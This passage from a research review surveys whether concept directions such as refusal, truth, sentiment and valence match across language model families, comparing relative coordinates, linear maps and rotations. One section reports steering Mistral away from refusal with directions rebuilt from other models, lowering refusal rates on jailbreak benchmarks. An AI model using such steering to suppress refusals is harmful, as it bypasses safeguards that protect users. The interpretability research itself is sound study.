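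uᵢ = cos(v, aᵢ − μ)

Here aᵢ is the model's activation for reference prompt i, and μ is its average activation over all 300. The average of these coordinates over several source models, c, describes a shared direction. To rebuild it in a new model, they added up that model's own reference activations:

v_new = c₁â₁ + c₂â₂ + … + c₃₀₀â₃₀₀

where âᵢ is aᵢ − μ in the new model, scaled to length 1.

The table gives the average cosine similarity between two models' relative coordinates for five of the contrasts and for all ten together. It also gives the AUROC of detectors tested on one model after training on the other families. "The four" are Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi.

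| Contrast | Similarity among the four | Similarity with Gemma | AUROC on the four | AUROC on Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.91 | 0.27 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Factuality | 0.83 | −0.12 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Sentiment | 0.76 | 0.11 | 0.88 | 0.61 |
| Mathematics | 0.94 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Science | 0.57 | −0.08 | 0.94 | 0.56 |
| All ten | 0.79 | 0.19 | 0.95 | 0.74 |

The four families agree closely, but Gemma differs from them. The figure of 0.79 somewhat overstates the agreement between models, because Kim and Han chose each model's layer from seven candidates to maximise this similarity. Each relative coordinate is roughly the score that a direction gives to one reference prompt, so a high similarity means that two directions score the 300 prompts alike. As with Lu and colleagues' axes, the scores can match closely even when the directions differ in ways those prompts hardly reveal.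 Of the 300 prompts, 120 came from safety or toxicity test sets and only 20 from film reviews, which may partly explain why refusal directions agreed better than sentiment directions.

### Exam questions and opinion polls

The contrast that Kim and Han call factuality compares exam questions with survey questions about people's opinions. Neither set contains claims that a model could represent as true or false, so the direction separates two kinds of question and provides no evidence that truth directions match across model families.

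Several other contrasts also compare different kinds of text. The toxicity contrast compares toxic online comments with news articles, and the mathematics contrast compares school word problems with exam questions on other subjects. Two models could agree on the toxicity direction, for example, just because both distinguish news from comments, regardless of how they represent harm.

The refusal contrast is better matched because its harmful and harmless requests come from one dataset, but the requests still differ in topic, in how harmful the model judges them to be and in whether it is about to refuse. Sentiment is perhaps the cleanest of the relevant contrasts, because both sides are film reviews. Its AUROC of 0.88 is lower than the perfect score for factuality, but it is better evidence that the model families share an evaluation.

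### Steering a model with other models' directions

Kim and Han trained the detectors in the table by fitting logistic regression to the relative coordinates of labelled prompts from the source models, without using the averaged directions. The detectors could therefore use any information in those coordinates. This explains how the factuality detector could reach 0.83 on Gemma even though Gemma's factuality direction pointed slightly away from the others.

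Kim and Han used steering to test the averaged directions themselves. With Mistral as the target, they compared the direction rebuilt from the other four families with Mistral's own. The table gives refusal rates on three sets of test prompts under the strongest steering in each direction.

| Test prompts | Direction | Away from refusal | No steering | Towards refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | Rebuilt | 64% | 81% | 86% |
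| WildJailbreak | Mistral's own | 58% | 81% | 89% |
| JailbreakBench | Rebuilt | 22% | 33% | 65% |
| JailbreakBench | Mistral's own | 10% | 33% | 54% |
| XSTest | Rebuilt | 54% | 86% | 100% |
| XSTest | Mistral's own | 39% | 86% | 94% |

The rebuilt direction clearly affects Mistral's behaviour, and on two of the three sets it produced more refusals than Mistral's own direction. But a "refusal" here is any output that a separate safety model, Llama Guard 3, classed as safe, which would include a harmless answer that did not decline the request. Strong steering also disturbs the model. On JailbreakBench, a random direction of the same size raised this refusal rate from 33 to 47 per cent, nearly half the rise from the rebuilt direction.

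The rebuilt sentiment direction was less effective than Mistral's own. Steering from one extreme to the other changed the positivity of Mistral's text by 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.50 for Mistral's own direction and 0.07 for a random one. As with refusal directions moved between languages, successful steering doesn't show that ordinary prompts activate the direction in the target model.

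### Translating truth and sentiment directions

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, did test true against false, using correct and incorrect answers to TruthfulQA questions. They also tested positive and negative Yelp reviews. Instead of relative coordinates, they fitted a linear map between each pair of models:

h_B ≈ M h_A + b

Here h_A and h_B are the two models' activations for the same text. M and b were fitted on 12,800 Wikipedia passages without any labels for truth or sentiment, so a translated direction can still represent its concept only if both models encode that concept in directions that correspond on neutral text.

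Because a steering vector is a displacement and a probe is a rule for computing a score, as Yao and colleagues noted, the two need different translations. A steering vector δ becomes Mδ in model B. To apply model A's probe w to model B, one first translates B's activation into A's space with a second map, N, and then takes the dot product with w:

w · (N h_B) = (Nᵀw) · h_B

The translated probe is therefore Nᵀw (the constant that the second map adds does not affect the ranking). This vector generally differs from Mw.

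Sadeghi and Becker tested every ordered pair of a Llama 3.1, a Qwen3.5 and a Gemma 3 model on two concepts, making twelve comparisons. Translated probes kept 81 to 91 per cent of the above-chance AUROC of the target model's own probes. Translated steering vectors kept 44 to 93 per cent of the effect of the target's own vectors, and in eleven of the twelve comparisons they kept a smaller share than the probes did.

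These figures make the gap between probes and steering vectors look more certain than it is. The target's own probes were nearly perfect, and AUROC changes little near its maximum even when the classes move closer together. On a scale without this ceiling, translated probes kept 65 to 79 per cent, still more than the steering vectors in nine comparisons. The maps also fitted the truth and sentiment texts less well than neutral text, which could have weakened the steering vectors. Nine of the twelve comparisons were inconclusive by thresholds the researchers had set in advance. Still, truth probes transferred well in every pair, which is much better evidence of a shared truth direction than Kim and Han's factuality contrast.

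Translation can fail even within one family. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) reports that steering vectors from smaller Llama 3 models mostly had similar effects in a larger one. But *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025), which moved vectors for languages between two sizes of Gemma 2, found that success depended heavily on the language. For Bulgarian, the smaller model's own vector succeeded 31 per cent of the time, while the translated vector succeeded 1 per cent of the time. Languages that are common in web text transferred better, so a map between models may miss concepts that are rare in its training data.

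Some tests are also too weak to distinguish a good translation from a poor one. In *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026), Agarwal translated directions between all 20 ordered pairs of five models. The translated directions succeeded 71.0 per cent of the time and the models' own directions 68.0 per cent, but the baseline rate was already 65.7 per cent, and the advantage of translated directions was not statistically significant.

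### Models that match up to a rotation

Fitting a rotation is a stricter test of whether two models share a geometry than fitting a general linear map, because a rotation preserves all lengths and angles, while a general linear map can stretch some directions and shrink others. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) ran this test on words, using 17 base models from five families. For each word, they computed the vector that most increases a model's tendency to write it. They fitted a rotation between two models on 6,000 words and tested it on 300 others.

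They judged success by a vector's side effects on words other than its target. For example, pushing a model towards "dog" should also raise "puppy" more than "carburetor". Across about 2,500 other words, the side effects of a rotated vector correlated at 0.78 with those of the target model's own vector in the middle layers. The best linear map reached 0.85, so the rotation's correlation was 92 per cent as high. Vectors moved with a mismatched rotation showed no positive correlation.

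Part of the explanation is that these models normalise each activation before each step, dividing it by its length. Murphy and Brostow prove that, because of this, the next step can compensate if a model's activations are all rotated or rescaled equally, but not if they are stretched in only some directions. Park and colleagues' stretch applies after the last normalisation, so the two results are compatible. The proof explains why the angles within each model are fixed, but not why two separately trained models should have similar angles.

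One explanation is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that models converge on a shared representation of the world as they grow, even when they train on different kinds of data. A simpler possibility is that language models learn from similar text and pick up the same statistics about which words occur together. When Murphy and Brostow removed such statistics from their comparison, agreement in late layers fell only from 0.78 to 0.72. They also rotated word vectors from language models into image classifiers that had never processed text. This raised the score of the matching image class, but only by 23 per cent as much as the classifier's own vector did.

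These results concern words such as "elephant", which name things that texts describe and photographs show. Honesty and harm have no comparable appearance, so agreement between models on these concepts more plausibly comes from shared human writing. For refusal, similar assistant training may also contribute, since all of Kim and Han's models had received it.

Success with relative coordinates supports the conclusion that these contrasts have similar positions among the reference prompts in different model families. Like other matches between models, it does not show whether a foundational axis or a relational structure underlies them.

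### Valence within and across families

How closely valence directions agree depends on which models are compared. Radwan and colleagues used the same nine emotional stories to extract a valence direction from each of 14 models. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the directions from the six sizes of Qwen3 averaged 0.995 with each other, but only 0.585 with those from other model families.

Agreement varied widely, mostly because three older small models, Pythia, TinyLlama and BLOOM, barely tracked human ratings of valence. Agreement between Qwen3 and Mistral was 0.939, and Llama 4 Scout and two Gemma models fell in between. The low average therefore mainly reflects models without a clear valence direction, rather than capable models with conflicting ones.

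Directions that match across model families can still have different causal effects. In Radwan's experiments, steering with valence directions worked in some families but not in others.

### Why does Gemma stand apart?

Gemma's low similarity in Kim and Han's comparison could come from the model, the choice of layers or the method. If Gemma represented these contrasts in its own way, it should also differ from other models in other comparisons, but it mostly does not. Scherbakov and colleagues report that their 1,036 vectors form a geometry shared across models, including the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B that Kim and Han used. Kim and Han also found low similarity for the smaller Gemma 2 2B. In *Atlas-Alignment*, Puri, Berend and colleagues (2025) took concepts that researchers had labelled in that model and rotated them into models from other families. In Llama models, the rotated concepts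 located features for chess and dreams and steered the text towards chosen themes.

Kim and Han's results suggest that Gemma encodes most of the same distinctions as the other families. Detectors trained only on Gemma had an average AUROC of 0.92 on Mistral, compared with 0.94 for detectors trained only on Llama. But on the harder task of assigning a prompt to one of the ten contrasts, accuracy was 16 per cent on Gemma and 83 per cent on the other four families. Both results could occur if Gemma's relative coordinates are all shifted in the same way, so that a detector picks the wrong contrast even though the two sides of each contrast remain partly separable.

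The choice of layer explains some of the gap. When Kim and Han read every model at five eighths of its depth, Gemma's layer stayed the same but the other models' layers changed. Average accuracy across the five families rose from 70 to 74 per cent, and the spread between families shrank. If the other four models scored about equally, these figures imply that Gemma's accuracy rose to about 38 per cent. The choice of layer also matters for valence. Radwan and colleagues read the second-to-last layer of every model, but the valence direction in Gemma 4 was clearest near the start. Van der Ben and colleagues also found that it faded in later layers.

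The remaining difference may come from using cosines. Suppose model C has the same representations as model A, except that the second number is ten times as large. A direction of (1, 1) in A becomes (1, 10) in C, and the two reference texts become (3, 40) and (4, −30). The relative coordinates change from (0.99, 0.14) to (1.00, −0.97), and the cosine between these lists is only 0.61. Relative coordinates cannot undo this stretch the way a linear map could. Model families do seem to differ in this way. Murphy and Brostow found that the advantage of a linear map over a rotation came mostly from rescaling individual axes.

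Gemma models may be especially prone to this problem. Sadeghi and Becker found that the average variance of an activation's numbers was about 0.01 in Llama and between 4,000 and 7,000 in Gemma 3. A few very large numbers would dominate the cosines, although a uniform difference in scale would not affect them. With a linear map, Gemma 3's sentiment direction worked well in Qwen for both probing and steering. Gemma's deviation therefore seems more likely to come from the method than from a fundamentally different way of representing these contrasts. There may also be a small real difference, since Gemma 3 agreed somewhat less with other families in Murphy and Brostow's comparison too (0.66 to 0.71, against an average of 0.78). Fitting linear maps between Kim and Han's five models and repeating their ten contrasts would show how much of the deviation remains.
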